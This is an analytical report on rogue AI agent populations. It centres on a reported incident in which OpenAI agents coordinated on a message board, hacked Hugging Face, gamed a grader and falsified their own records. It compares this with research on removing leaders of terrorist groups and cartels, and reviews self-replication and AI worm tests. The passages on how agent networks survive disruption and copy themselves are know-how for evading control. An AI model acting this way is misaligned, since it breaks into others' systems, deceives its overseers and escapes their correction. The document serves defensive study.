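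The new agents could not read the old messages, but their model had learned from that period. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of its training to June 11, when the model had access to the store and its notes. OpenAI found that over one of the training runs behind the model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, while the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Rebuilding the store did not change the model's weights or remove the impossible tasks, and those tasks alone might have been enough to make agents look for help again.

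The second interruption came at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, when a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment. The investigators do not know why, but they suspect that some outside process shut the agents down, since no agent on the board seems to have expected it. By then, all eleven agents that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone, and activity fell steeply, so the interruption looks at first like a successful decapitation.

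But the attack continued for another day. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents collected more of Hugging Face's credentials that afternoon, joined its private network shortly before 23:00, and were downloading its source code by 00:50 on July 13. Another agent, CDA23, became an important coordinator that day and signed more messages than any other agent. Activity may instead have fallen because the attack had turned up little about the grader and was losing its appeal.

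Later on July 13, Hugging Face revoked the agents' access. At its request, the cloud company Modal also closed off a hijacked customer workspace that the agents had been using as a base. One agent posted on the board that a credential no longer worked. Another thought the errors meant a service was overloaded and decided to wait. The attack on Hugging Face ended, but the same day agents gained administrator powers over OpenAI's package store. They had been preparing that break-in since at least 03:06, so it was probably not just a response to the lockout.

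The fourth event was a change in membership. After July 13, a later set of agents found the board, learned from it how to sign messages, and sent many more signed messages than the first group had. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator access. Much of what the first group had learned was still available after its agents were gone. Early on July 20, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

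| Event | Ordinary members | Coordinators | Board and records | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store rebuilt, July 6 | Replaced by new runs | Replaced by new runs | Lost | New boards on July 8 |
| Mass exit, July 12 | Many lost | All eleven identified lost | Kept | Less activity, but the attack continued |
| Access revoked, July 13 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Attack on Hugging Face ended |
| New agents arrive, after July 13 | Mostly new | Mostly new | Kept | Old methods and tools reused |

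None of these events removed the coordinators while leaving the ordinary members in place. Both groups disappeared together on July 12, so activity could have dropped because the population lost its leaders, its workers, or both. The list of eleven is also suspect, because an AI model drew it up based on agents' prominence in an attack that peaked on July 11. An agent that took charge on July 12 was less likely to make the list. A proper test would stop only the coordinators in some runs and the same number of randomly chosen agents in others.

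On July 9, the founder handed over to its successor, the closest the board came to a change of leadership with nothing else changing. The board kept growing afterward, and continued to grow as the successor's share of assignments shrank. That suggests coordinators were easy to replace, but a voluntary handover with full notes is much less disruptive than a sudden loss.

### How far this was a covert network

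The agents coordinated but did little of the hiding that defines a covert network. They often reasoned about getting past automated checks and fooling the grader, but the investigators found only rare, weak reasoning about avoiding detection by people. The clearest examples involved Hugging Face, where agents attached bland, false descriptions to harmful changes.

In the Lindelauf model, the board gave the group an information score close to 1, because nearly every agent could read nearly every message, and a secrecy score close to 0, because anyone who found the board could discover every agent that had posted. The investigators later traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had posted them, and six more to a likely author.

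The model would predict that such a group gets caught quickly, and in a sense it did. A team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board around May 26. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert recognized that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the store as an improvised board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance at the time. The agents went on for weeks because the people who saw them did not understand what they were seeing, not because the agents were well hidden.

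The case therefore shows how well agents can coordinate when secrecy barely constrains them. A population that expected to be pursued could not keep a public list of its members' names, plans and discoveries. If it divided into cells, useful customs and stolen credentials would spread more slowly.

The agents also depended entirely on OpenAI, their opponent. They ran on its systems and did not copy themselves, so their numbers grew only when the company started new batches, as it did on July 10 and 11. They left small control programs running on Hugging Face's machines, but these programs could not make decisions or act without the agents. The agents were an extreme kind of provider-dependent population, because one company controlled the weights and the harnesses and could stop every run.

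OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, to measure what the models could do. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and harness from those products cut the models' tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym by more than 99%. That result may not hold for models whose operators don't want to restrain them.

### Limits of the evidence

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13 and to seven agreed questions. These limits excluded the origins of the behavior in training, the July 19 break-in at OpenAI, and the company's response. OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information from the published report, though the authors say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

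The investigators spent six days on site over three visits, during which their findings changed a good deal. They started with about 80 transcripts and then received about 200 more, but these covered only about 30% of the activity. The final set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90%. On the third visit they also learned that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain falsified entries. Those they found were all small tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden cases.

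The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the analysis. They made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, such as omitting a large amount of data from an early chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators warn that this may have made those agents' coordination look more impressive than it was, and they could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

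This affects some findings more than others. The number of messages and the existence of signatures can be checked directly against the data, but judgments about why agents joined the attack, or which of them were its main coordinators, rest mostly on one AI's reading of another's reasoning. OpenAI's own report does little to help with these judgments. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report contains almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words.

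### The Cooperative AI Foundation's reading

On the day both reports came out, the Cooperative AI Foundation, a funder of research on cooperation involving AI, published Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which compares the July case with two others. It relies on an earlier talk by OpenAI's staff and describes the outside investigations as ongoing, so the METR report can be used to check some of its claims.

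In one of the other two cases, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5. Instances of the model pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, and coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories. In the other, a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Anthropic's Claude for espionage by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces and giving them to different agents. These agents served human commanders, so the case is weaker evidence about populations that organize themselves.

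Anderson's first lesson is that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe. GTG-1002 is the best example, since no single agent had a task that looked dangerous. The July agents are a weaker example because, as Anderson concedes, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The group may have attracted misbehaving agents more than it caused agents to misbehave. The METR data give some support to both explanations. Most of the agents that found the board were stuck and looking for shortcuts, but hundreds then dropped other projects to attack a company that they had shown little interest in before.

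The second lesson is that failures can be correlated. Something in a shared environment that leads one instance astray may mislead many others at once, even if the model has no lasting hidden goal. The rush to join on July 11 strongly supports this. It also led Anderson to recommend that the AI monitoring a group be a different model from its members, ideally from a different family. The METR investigators could not follow that advice when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to study its own instances.

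Anderson also expects rogue groups to adopt more ambitious goals over time. An agent with a large goal has more reason to recruit help, and groups that survive attempts to remove them will tend to be the more persistent ones. The July case is poor evidence for this, as Anderson partly acknowledges. The agents' methods escalated from asking for a missing idea to breaking into a company, but most of them still had the same goal on July 11 as on July 8, which was to get a passing score on a test.

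Training agents to work together may make them more likely to defer to a group, as OpenAI suspects happened here, but training them to resist or outdo each other also has risks. In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, Claude agents with conflicting instructions for the same code tried to shut one another down, and some resorted to self-replicating malware.

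## Removing leaders and well-connected members

Decapitation means killing, capturing or disabling a network's leaders to weaken it. Freeman (2014) notes in *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership (and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting)* that for every case in which decapitation worked, there is a similar one in which it did not. Peru's capture of Abimael Guzmán in 1992 crippled his Shining Path guerrillas' attempt to take power. A year later, Colombian and American forces killed the drug trafficker Pablo Escobar, but the cocaine trade continued.

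### Counting what happens after a leader falls

Individual cases can be chosen to support either view, so researchers have counted outcomes across many groups. *When Heads Roll* (2009), by the political scientist Jenna Jordan, was a large early count. According to a summary in The Wilson Quarterly, *No Martyr Left Behind* (2010), Jordan collected 298 incidents between 1945 and 2004 in which 96 organizations lost a leader to arrest or killing. Smaller and younger groups were more likely to collapse. Groups with fewer than 25 members collapsed 54% of the time, compared with 9% for groups with more than 10,000. Nearly a third of the groups under ten years old dissolved, but none of those that had lasted 40 years did. Fewer than 5% of religious groups collapsed, compared with a third of ideological ones.

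Jordan also found that 70% of the groups that never lost a leader this way had collapsed, a higher share than among the groups that did, and suggested that decapitation may even invigorate some groups. But the authorities have little time to catch the leader of a group that falls apart within months, so short-lived groups are overrepresented among those that never lost one. Counting incidents instead of groups also makes decapitation look less effective, because a group that survives six losses counts as six failures, while a group that collapses after its first loss counts as only one success.

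Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), avoided the first problem by using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare treatments. The method compares groups of the same age and estimates how much more likely those that have lost a leader are to end in a given year. Price studied 207 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2008, most of which had carried out at least four attacks and killed someone. Price considered a group to have ended after two years without a violent attack. Groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end, depending on how long Price assumed the effect of the loss would last.

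Losing a leader had less effect on older groups. In a group's first year, it made the group nearly nine times as likely to end, and after ten years the effect was about half as large. Price adds that the effect may vanish at about twenty years. The formula behind this estimate, *e* raised to the power 2.17 − 0.073*t* for a group *t* years old, still gives a factor of 2 at twenty years and doesn't fall to 1 (no effect) until about thirty, so the statement about twenty years presumably reflects the margin of error.

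The raw counts show a smaller difference than the multipliers do. By 2008, 93 of the 131 groups that had lost a leader had ended (71%), compared with 44 of the 76 that had not lost one (58%). (The article's text gives slightly different totals.) The multipliers are larger because they account for when each group lost its leader, but they also depend more on the model being right.

Price and Jordan both leave open the possibility that losing a leader is a symptom of a group's decline. A government that is winning has more informers and controls more territory, so it catches more leaders, but it would often have won without catching them. Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work* (2012), addressed this problem by comparing successful attempts on leaders with failed ones, because luck often decides which attempts succeed. In 1916, for example, a team recruited by the American general John Pershing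 poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who reportedly drank at least half of it and was only mildly ill.

Johnston found 118 attempts to remove insurgent leaders in a sample of 90 counterinsurgency campaigns from 1975 to 2003, and 46 of them succeeded. A campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end in the year of a successful attempt than in the year of a failed one, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. These are large effects, since only about 9% of campaigns ended in a typical year. Fewer people died and insurgents attacked less often when an attempt succeeded, although these differences were statistically significant only after Johnston controlled for the region and the type of attempt.

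The design works only if successful and failed attempts are otherwise alike. Johnston compared them on measures including national wealth, army size and elevation, and found a noticeable difference only in population. Failed attempts could also have caused a backlash, making the successful ones look better by comparison. In a separate analysis that included years without any attempt, failed attempts made almost no difference, while successful ones still helped the government.

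### Why the studies disagree

Researchers disagree partly over what counts as success. Jordan counted the removal of a leader as successful only if the group ended within two years. Price thought this far too strict and compared it to rejecting chemotherapy because of its short-term side effects. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, replied that only about 30% of the groups in Price's study that lost their leaders ended within two years. A group that ends ten years after its leader's death may well have ended for another reason.

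The samples also differ, since Johnston studied insurgencies, which need not target civilians, while Price and Jordan studied terrorist groups. Jordan thinks the top leader may matter more in an insurgency, and points out that Johnston's data stop in 2003, before many strikes that failed to destroy the targeted groups.

Jordan and Price reached nearly opposite conclusions about religious groups. Jordan found them the hardest to break. Price found that they were 77% less likely to end than nationalist groups overall, but almost five times as likely to end when both had lost a leader. Jordan and Price could both be partly right if religious groups are durable but unusually dependent on one person. However, Price's data included only 53 religious groups, of which 19 had ended, so a few more cases could change the roughly fivefold estimate considerably.

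For populations of AI agents, the most important question is whether decentralized groups withstand the loss of a leader better than hierarchies do, and none of these studies measured it well. Price's only indicator of structure, which Price called "self-admittedly weak", was whether a group had one leader or several, and this made no significant difference. Johnston wrote that there was little evidence that decentralized groups are more resilient, and that scattered cells might struggle to organize anything large. Jordan answered that a group that breaks up into cells because it has lost its leader is different from one that was already decentralized. In her case studies, the groups that were already decentralized withstood attacks on their leaders better. Her distinction is reasonable, but case studies are weaker evidence than the counts on either side of the main dispute.

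Jordan's later article, *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (2014), argues that bureaucracy and community support help groups survive. Bureaucracy provides a clear way to choose a successor, and the surrounding community provides resources. Al-Qaeda had some of both. IMLebanon's *Decapitating terrorist groups very often backfires* reports that Jordan counted 109 American strikes on al-Qaeda's leadership between 2001 and 2011, while attacks by the group and its affiliates rose steadily. The core became less deadly, but the affiliates became deadlier. This one case can't rule out that attacks would have risen faster without the strikes.

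Jordan's 2019 book, *Leadership Decapitation*, expanded the data to 1,276 cases from 1970 to 2016. According to a review published by NDU Press (2023), removing the top leader reduced terrorist activity more than removing the layer of leaders below. Stanford University Press's summary of the book adds that religious and separatist groups often draw on beliefs their communities already hold, so they don't need a leader to keep restating them.

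*Leadership decapitation in civil war* (Erdoğdu, 2025) reports that researchers are still far from a consensus, and argues that they have concentrated on a group's ability to fight and neglected what happens to negotiations. An arrested leader, unlike a dead one, can still negotiate. On present evidence, losing the top leader probably makes a young group more likely to collapse, but most groups survive any single loss. Johnston, whose results are among the most favorable to removing leaders, calls it no "silver bullet" and recommends it only as part of a wider campaign.

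### Cartels that splinter

Under Price's theory, removing leaders should fail against drug cartels. The theory holds that terrorist leaders are hard to replace because their groups are violent, secret and held together by values that a leader has to express. Cartels are also violent and secret, but they exist to make money, which attracts a steady supply of successors.

Most of the evidence since 2006 comes from Mexico, where the government began a campaign that year to arrest or kill the heads of trafficking organizations. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015) examined the effects. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, the main result was that homicides rose by more than 30% over the next six months in municipalities where the authorities removed a kingpin, and the violence spread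 to neighboring places, especially along transport routes.

Good Authority's *Taking out cartel leaders doesn't reduce drug flows or violence* lists four reasons the same researchers proposed: would-be successors fight each other, rival cartels attack an organization that looks weak, low-level members who no longer answer to anyone start preying on local people, and the cartel may strike back at the government.

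Lindo and Padilla-Romo reached a similar result in a separate study, *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*. They found that the extra deaths were mostly of working-age men, the people most likely to be in the drug trade. Domestic violence and infant mortality did not change, which makes it less likely that conditions in these places were getting worse generally.

Phillips (2015), in *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence*, found that violence fell in the short term only when the leader was of middle rank and was arrested instead of killed. Violence later rose as the organizations fragmented and new ones formed to serve the market. The results for political groups differ. Price found that killing and capturing leaders both shortened a group's life, and Jordan found in a book that removing the top leader had more effect than removing those just below.

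Even in Mexico, the pattern has limits. The Mexico Violence Resource Project notes that further fragmentation may not add to the violence once criminal groups have split beyond some point, and that researchers do not fully understand how removing a leader causes violence. The killing of Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes (El Mencho), who led the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, is a new test. Filter's *The Kingpin Effect* reported that he had no clear successor and predicted fighting both inside the cartel and with its rivals. Six months of homicide figures would be better evidence than this forecast.

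The cartel studies also show that a group's collapse can be a misleading measure of success. A cartel that splits into five smaller gangs no longer exists, but the people living nearby may be worse off. Defenders who remove the coordinators of rogue AI agents should likewise judge the result by what the remaining agents do next.

Two of the four Mexican mechanisms require something worth fighting over, and a population of copies with similar aims may have no succession struggle and no rivals waiting to attack. Removing coordinators could still lead to a loss of restraint, but only if the coordinators were the ones restraining the others. In July 2026, an agent on the message board stopped another OpenAI agent from emailing a researcher by vetoing the idea, and the veto did not depend on rank. Removing that group's coordinators would have taken away a way of sharing out work, but there is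 little sign that they were restraining the other agents.

### How many members must go before a network breaks up

A hub is a member or shared tool through which an unusually large share of a network's connections run. It may be a courier or forger who has no authority but is better connected than the leader. Network scientists have worked out how many members an opponent must remove before the rest stop forming one large connected group.

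An opponent might remove members at random. Following a link tends to lead to a member with more links than average, because well-connected members sit at the end of more links. That member's expected number of links is *k*, the mean of the squared degree (number of links) divided by the mean degree. One of those is the link just followed, which leaves *k* − 1 others. If the opponent has removed a fraction *f* of the members, on average (1 − *f*)(*k* − 1) of these other links lead to remaining members.

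As long as that number is above 1, each step opens up more than one further step on average, and the network holds together. Below 1, the trails die out and the survivors are left in small fragments. Setting the expression equal to 1 gives the break-up threshold:

*f* = 1 − 1/(*k* − 1)

Reuven Cohen and colleagues published this result in 2000, in *Resilience of the Internet to Random Breakdowns*. In a large network with randomly placed links, averaging four per member, the mean squared degree is 20. So *k* is 5 and the threshold is 75%, the share of members that must be removed before the rest break into small disconnected groups.

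A network of 10,000 members can have the same average if 100 hubs have 202 links each and everyone else has two. The mean squared degree then rises to 412 and *k* to 103, so an opponent picking at random would have to remove 99% of the members. Most of those removed would have had only two links, and the surviving hubs would keep connecting the rest.

An opponent who knows who the hubs are can break up the network by removing only those 100 people, 1% of its members. Everyone else started with two links, each with a slightly better than even chance of leading to a hub. Once the hubs are gone, the average remaining member is in a fragment of about three people.

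The same calculation gives these thresholds for three large networks, all with an average of four links per member.

| How links are distributed | Removing members at random | Removing the best-connected first |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has exactly four | 67% | 67% |
| Links fall at random | 75% | 36% |
| 1% have 202, the rest have two | 99% | About 1% |

A network that relies more heavily on hubs withstands random losses better but is more vulnerable to an opponent who knows which nodes are the hubs. *Error and Attack Tolerance of Complex Networks* (2000), by Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási, made this contrast famous. In a simulated hub-heavy network, randomly removing 5% of the nodes barely changed the average distance between the remaining nodes, while removing the best-connected 5% doubled it.

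The opponent has to know the network very well. In a very large network like the one in the last row, the main group would shrink but survive if even one hub in a hundred escaped. Maps of covert networks, such as Krebs's map of the September 11 hijackers, are rarely that complete. Members who know that connections attract attention also have a reason to avoid becoming hubs.

The agents on the July message board were an extreme case, because nearly all of them could read nearly everything. If each of the 1,200 agents counts as linked to all the others, the threshold is above 99.9%, so almost all of them would have had to be removed before the rest were isolated. Choosing targets carefully would not have helped, because every agent had the same number of links. The board was the hub, and attacking it means cutting communication rather than removing members.

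A population divided into cells would be easier to break up. If only one instance in each cell could reach other cells, stopping those instances would separate the cells. This might still have little effect on their work, because each cell would have every skill that its model has, whereas an isolated human cell may lack a bomb-maker or a forger.

### Networks that repair themselves

Members of real networks look for new partners when they lose old ones, and the break-up threshold does not account for this. In the hub-heavy example, removing the 100 hubs leaves about 5,000 fragments. Adding 5,000 well-placed links, roughly one for every two survivors, would reconnect them.

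Paul Duijn, Victor Kashirin and Peter Sloot simulated this kind of repair in *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption* (2014). They started with Dutch police intelligence on people involved in growing cannabis, a business in which different people provide the premises, equipment, electricity and labor. In the simulations, an opponent removed members one at a time, either at random or by targeting hubs, brokers between groups, or people with particular roles. After each removal, members who had lost a partner found a replacement. Some versions favored replacements who were already close by in the network, and others favored people who were already well connected.

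Disruption worked much less well than the static thresholds would suggest, and the networks could even become more efficient after targeted attacks. People who had worked through a broker had to deal with one another directly, which shortened the routes between them, but the additional contacts also made the network easier to see. Duijn and colleagues concluded that the police should intervene early, before a network has organized itself to absorb losses, and should expect disruption to take sustained effort.

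In *Structural Resilience and Recovery of a Criminal Network after Disruption* (2023), Tomáš Diviák simulated nine ways of disrupting a real street gang's network, followed by several kinds of recovery. Removing the most central and highest-ranking members did the most immediate damage, but how the remaining members formed new ties mattered more in the long run. The network became more compact than before when members tended to befriend friends of friends, and it disintegrated when they lost their preference for popular partners.

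Real networks do not always rebuild in the way Duijn's simulations suggest. The drug network in *Come at the king, you best not miss* became more cautious after its loss. A trafficker who has just seen a partner arrested may wait, or wonder who informed the police, whereas simulated members find a new supplier whenever they need one. Arrests therefore do some of their damage by making the remaining members cautious, which slows rebuilding.

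The OpenAI agents showed little caution about new partners and followed instructions from strangers whose names they could not check. Agents that accept partners so easily should repair a broken network much faster than drug traffickers, provided they have somewhere to meet. If Diviák's finding carries over to AI agents, a defender would gain more by making them wary of each other, or by removing the places where they find each other, than by choosing the right instances to stop. Nobody has run such simulations on networks of AI agents.

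### What a coordinator has that others lack

Price argues that decapitation works only if the leader matters to the group's success and is hard to replace. A human leader can meet both conditions by holding scarce skill, authority or contacts, and AI coordinators differ from human leaders on each of these.

The clearest difference between human groups and AI populations is skill. In Sri Lanka, the authorities twice captured Rohana Wijeweera, who had planned the uprisings of the JVP, a communist insurgency. Both times, according to Johnston, his subordinates failed to carry out his plans and the group quickly lost. In a population of agents running on one model, every instance could carry out a written plan as well as the instance that wrote it. A mixed population could be more vulnerable if its coordinators ran on a stronger model than the rest. If a company could withdraw that model, the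 remaining agents might not be capable of carrying out the coordinators' plans.

Authority is harder to judge. After West German police arrested Andreas Baader, a founder of the Red Army Faction, others tried to lead the group. Price writes that they may have been better managers, but they lacked his standing as an ideologue and never had the same control. The main early coordinator in July didn't need that kind of standing, which suggests that a stranger with useful instructions could coordinate the others.

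The signatures that agents began using on July 13 could make some coordinators harder to replace than any agent was in the first days of the board. Once agents trust a name because of the cryptographic key behind it, a successor can prove its claim only if the coordinator passed on its key or named the successor in a signed message before stopping.

Jordan found that some groups lose direction without a leader because their followers never fully absorbed the ideas. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo mixed Buddhism, Christian prophecy and New Age medicine into beliefs that its leader had to keep explaining. It lost more than 90% of its members during the 1990s, the decade in which he was arrested. Instances of one model don't need anyone to explain their shared dispositions to them, so they wouldn't lose direction for this reason if a leader were removed.

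Few members of human groups know the group's contacts and plans, partly because leaders withhold them. According to Price, leaders do this because the state could capture and use written procedures, and because a well-trained deputy might take over. Guzmán surrounded himself with lieutenants but prepared none of them to command. This fear of being replaced was absent in July, when the founder sent all its notes to its successor as soon as it was asked.

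Any hunted population has a reason to avoid keeping records that investigators could find. Jordan points out that some groups accept the risk, as al-Qaeda in Iraq did when it kept bureaucratic records. AI agents may have less choice, since an instance that stops loses whatever it has not written down. The notes that make a coordinator easy to replace are also the ones an investigator most wants to find. Johnston describes how Italian authorities used information from captured Red Brigades leaders to dismantle the rest of the group. A company that locates a coordinator could similarly preserve evidence by saving its files and working memory before stopping it. If the company deleted the coordinator first, it would lose the notes while the remaining agents kept their copy.

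Three things could still make a particular instance hard to replace. The first is what it remembers but hasn't written down. An agent that has run for days has seen which approaches failed and which partners did what they promised, and its notes will leave some of that out. A replacement can read the notes and rediscover the rest, which might take minutes or days. It would take longer for work that depends on a long history with particular people, such as a fraud in which a victim has come to trust the agent.

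Removing an agent can also matter because of the credentials it holds. If only one instance has the password to an account, or the key to the population's money, stopping that instance can cut off all the others from the account or the money. This doesn't work if other agents have copied the password. The owner of a service can also cut off access without finding the instance, by revoking the credential. In July, the attack on Hugging Face continued for a day after its main coordinators suddenly left, and ended when the company revoked the agents' access.

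The third is budget, the only one of the three that can't be copied at all. In July, the founder's successor had a much larger budget than the founder. Stopping the few agents with large budgets reduces the work the population can still do in proportion to their share of the total budget. Losing them would matter less to agents that earn or steal their own money, since those agents could fund another coordinator.

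Governments target leaders largely because they cannot catch everyone. When one company runs every instance, it can simultaneously stop all those it recognizes as rogue, so sorting the coordinators from the rest only wastes time. Choosing targets matters more when each removal is slow or expensive, as it would be against self-hosted agents in many countries, where each machine might need its own court order. But a defender is also likely to know least about these populations, including which instances are the coordinators.

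Johnston wrote that an experiment on removing leaders would be neither desirable nor feasible, so he had to rely on luck to separate the successful attempts from the failed ones. Researchers could run such an experiment on AI agents in a sealed test environment, by comparing how much work a group completes after losing its coordinators with how much it completes after losing agents at random. Erasing the coordinators' notes in half of each set of runs would separate the effect of losing an agent from the effect of losing its notes. If stopping coordinators does lasting damage only when their notes are also erased, defenders should focus on finding the notes.

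## How lost members are replaced: recruitment and copying

Removing members weakens a network only if the network loses them faster than it replaces them. The survivors can form new links with each other, but that doesn't replace the lost labor. Human networks have to recruit, which takes time and either persuasion or force. AI agents can add members faster.

### How Mexico's cartels keep their numbers up

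Mexican cartels lose thousands of members a year to prison and to fights with each other, yet the violence has grown. Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, tried to work out how the cartels manage this. Nobody has a list of cartel members, so they estimated membership from the losses. Their model covers 150 cartels and calculates how the size of each one changes from week to week:

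change in size = recruits − arrests − deaths in fights with other cartels − dropouts

In the model, recruitment, arrests, deaths and dropouts each depend on cartel size in a different way. A cartel gains recruits in proportion to its membership. The model gives the state a fixed capacity of about 110 arrests a week across all cartels, so each member's risk of arrest falls as total membership grows. Deaths depend on the product of the two rivals' sizes, adjusted for how widely they fight and how many allies they have. Dropouts rise with the square of a cartel's size, so they hardly affect small cartels but keep large ones from growing forever.

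The researchers looked for the cartel membership and rates that best matched Mexico's records of murders, missing people and imprisonments from 2012 to 2022. They assumed that 10% of the deaths and disappearances and 5% of the imprisonments involved cartel members. On these assumptions, the cartels grew from 115,000 members to about 175,000 over the decade. In 2021 they recruited 19,300 people and lost 6,500 to killings and 5,700 to arrests.

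According to the published abstract, which the Complexity Science Hub reproduces, cartels must recruit 350 to 370 people a week to avoid collapse. But their losses in 2021 were only about 235 a week. The higher figure looks like the number they recruited while growing, rather than the number they needed.

The model gives these forecasts for 2027, compared with 2022:

| Policy | Weekly deaths | Cartel members |
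|---|---|---|
| No change | +40% | +26% |
| Twice as many arrests | +8% | +6% |
| Half as much recruitment | −25% | −11% |

Doubling arrests would prevent most of the increase in homicides and membership expected from doing nothing. According to the abstract, more arrests would increase both, but that is true only in comparison with 2022. Halving recruitment would do much better, although even if recruitment ended completely, violence would take three years to return to its 2012 level. In an interview with AS/COA, an organization that covers Latin American affairs, Prieto-Curiel proposed reducing recruitment through social and rehabilitation programs and penalties for enlisting people.

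*Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law* (Rojas, 2023) criticizes both the original paper's title and its estimates. Calling less recruitment "the only way" ignores the option of combining it with more arrests, which works better in the model than either policy alone. The assumed shares of 10% and 5% were guesses, and the researchers varied them by only about a fifth in each direction, so their range of 160,000 to 185,000 members probably understates the uncertainty. Rojas also points out that a cartel's losses are not enough to work out its size, because 100,000 members recruiting 1% of their number replace the same losses as 50,000 recruiting 2%. *Reducing Cartel Violence* (Prieto-Curiel, Grass and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the original researchers, treats the problem as a choice of how to divide money between social programs and security.

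The membership estimate is therefore uncertain, but the model's conclusion about arrests is more reliable. If recruitment rises with membership and arrests do not, then above a certain size cartels recruit members faster than arrests remove them. In the model, cartels lose 110 members a week to arrests and gain 2.52 recruits a week for every thousand members. Leaving out killings and dropouts, these balance at about 44,000 members, far below even the 2012 estimate. Rojas's objection doesn't change this comparison. If the cartels had half as many members, they would have to be recruiting at twice the rate per member, and the balance point would also fall by half.

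### Early tests of copying

A population of AI agents can gain members in three ways. Its agents can copy themselves, they can recruit agents that were working on something else, and people who know nothing about the population can launch new agents that join it. Researchers have tested copying more than the other two.

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), splits self-replication into four parts: getting money or computing power, obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running, and the researchers concluded that the models did not yet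 pose a credible threat.

AISI's *RepliBench* announcement explains that the tests used simulated services where possible and measured each part separately. A model that passed every part might still fail to combine them. The scores could also be too low, since some models claimed to have finished when they had done nothing, and others noticed they were in a simulation and refused. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best score on 11 of the tests rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by the summer of 2025. Models were still weakest at installing copies and keeping access.

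Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai asked agents to do a version of the whole task at once and reached a more alarming conclusion. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reported that two models succeeded in more than half of their attempts. Pan, Dai and colleagues then tested 32 models ten times each in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), and 11 succeeded at least once. An attempt counted as a success only if the copy ran separately from the original and responded to requests. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion.

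The Fudan agents copied themselves inside a test environment, to a machine they could already access. They did not have to earn money, break in or survive an attempt to remove them. These conditions explain much of the disagreement with AISI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, judged that the Fudan results made autonomous replication weakly plausible and the AISI results made it weakly implausible. It noted that neither study showed an agent replicating over a long period against realistic obstacles.

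### The tests of 2026

The 2026 tests removed some of this help. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, required agents to break into the target machine before installing a copy there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Neither could reach its own weights, which Anthropic holds, so they installed an open-weight model instead. Among open-weight models copying themselves, Qwen3.6-27B did best, succeeding in 33% of runs. It is small enough to run on a single chip that rents for a dollar or two an hour. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused, and some models refused often.

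In one trial, the researchers gave a single prompt to a copy of Qwen3.6-27B in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one spread to India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. The researchers stopped it while the last copy could still have continued.

Most chains would have broken much earlier. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of its attempts on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third, so with one try at each, it would have completed the chain about once in a thousand attempts. The targets were also easy. Each had one simple weakness, no further defenses and suitable chips, and the researchers told the agent where to find each target. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the open internet would be the main bottleneck.

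Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers released an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, on an isolated network. Individual agents were unreliable at breaking in, but no single copy was essential, so the others could keep trying until an attack worked. In fifteen runs of seven days each, the worm reached an average of 20.4 of the network's 33 machines, through as many as seven generations of copies, according to a summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Growth from one machine to about 21 in a week is equivalent to doubling about every day and a half. The researchers had deliberately made the network vulnerable, and nobody was trying to remove the worm.

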